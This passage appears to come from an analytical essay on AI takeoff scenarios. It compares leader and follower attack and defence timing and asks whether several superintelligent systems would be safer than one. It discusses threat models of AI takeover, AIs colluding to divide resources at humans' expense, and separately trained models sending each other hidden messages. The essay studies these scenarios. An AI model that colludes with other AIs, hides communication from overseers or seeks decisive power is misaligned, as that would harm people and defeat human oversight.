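If the follower's takeoff is faster than the leader's, the last term is negative. In the earlier case, the lag was 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days. If the leader's takeoff lasts 180 days and the follower's lasts 120, the follower has its defence ready on day 183 and the leader can attack on day 186, so both systems now survive. A slower takeoff puts the follower at greater risk. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that safety constraints might slow a system down, so a careful developer could be in more danger than its lag alone would indicate.

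One reason a follower might be quicker is that it can copy the leader's findings, which makes the length of takeoff matter again. Suppose copying saves the follower a tenth of the takeoff time. In the same example, it saves 3 days of a 30-day takeoff, far too few to help. If the takeoff lasts more than 570 days, the follower saves more than 57 days and has its defence ready before the attack. Long takeoffs therefore favour several systems, as Bostrom argued, provided that followers can learn from the leader.

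Sharing ideas can also shorten the lag itself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo considers projects that keep all their ideas to themselves, so the lag in months stays the same. If most ideas are public, however, the lag shrinks as the field speeds up. Suppose the leader has twelve secret ideas and everyone has access to the rest. Those twelve ideas put it a year ahead when the field produces one idea a month, but just over five weeks ahead when the field produces ten.

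Bostrom and the model also differ on what decides a fight. In the model, a finished defence works perfectly, even against a far more capable attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a takeoff's shape would matter if relative strength affected the outcome. One formula they suggest gives the leader a chance of winning of

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the resources that the leader and follower devote to the fight, and *m* determines how much an advantage counts. Suppose *m* is 1, the leader is three months ahead and these resources grow in line with capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.19 times as strong and has a 54 per cent chance of winning. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as strong and has an 89 per cent chance. This seems more realistic than a defence that never fails, and it makes the speed of progress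 important even when both takeoffs last equally long.

### Are several systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner is aligned. In a large population of systems, about a tenth should be aligned and could speak up for people. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They see the main danger as a long war between the systems, with people as casualties.

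The argument depends on the number of separate chances. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a world with a handful of competing AIs from one with an almost unlimited number. Today's industry looks much more like the first. In an interview published by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects between one and five companies, each with a million copies of one to three leading AIs. He counts this as roughly ten minds, since copies share their values.

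If each mind independently had a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, ten minds would be too few to guarantee that one in ten was. The table shows the chance that enough of them would be friendly.

| Friendly systems needed to protect people | Chance with ten independent systems | Chance with one system |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | 10% |

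Ten systems are much safer than one if a single friendly system can protect people from the other nine, but slightly more dangerous if protecting people takes three friendly systems.

The ten systems are also unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw that gives one system bad values may well do the same to the rest. In the extreme case, all ten are friendly or none is, and the chance of at least one friendly system is 10 per cent in every row. If this extreme case and full independence are equally likely, the chance is 38 per cent. That is still well above 10 per cent, but more varied training methods would raise it.

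Yudkowsky and Soares don't think having several AIs would protect people. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare people to a few children who try to govern a city of sociopaths by keeping its factions at odds. Sooner or later the factions would notice that they could take the children's treasure and divide it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that separately trained models can already send each other hidden messages. A commenter in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* compares the situation to that of European colonial powers, which fought one another but often left their native allies out of the eventual peace deals. On this view, AIs could reach agreements at people's expense even while they remained rivals.

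Collusion may be difficult, since current agents that serve different users often cooperate badly. Superintelligent systems might coordinate far better, though, so this is only weak reassurance.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a group of AIs to leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us", as they write in the If Anyone Builds It note on their single-AI story. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on that exception, so the two sides disagree mostly about how likely it is that any of the systems would care about humans, and whether a friendly minority would have enough power to bargain for people.

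Even if several systems would be safer than one, adding more projects might not improve safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would shorten the lags between them, but would also make it harder to avoid building power-seeking AI, or to detect and shut down a dangerous system. They are more confident in measures that don't require extra developers, such as making a failed attack worse for the system that attempts it.
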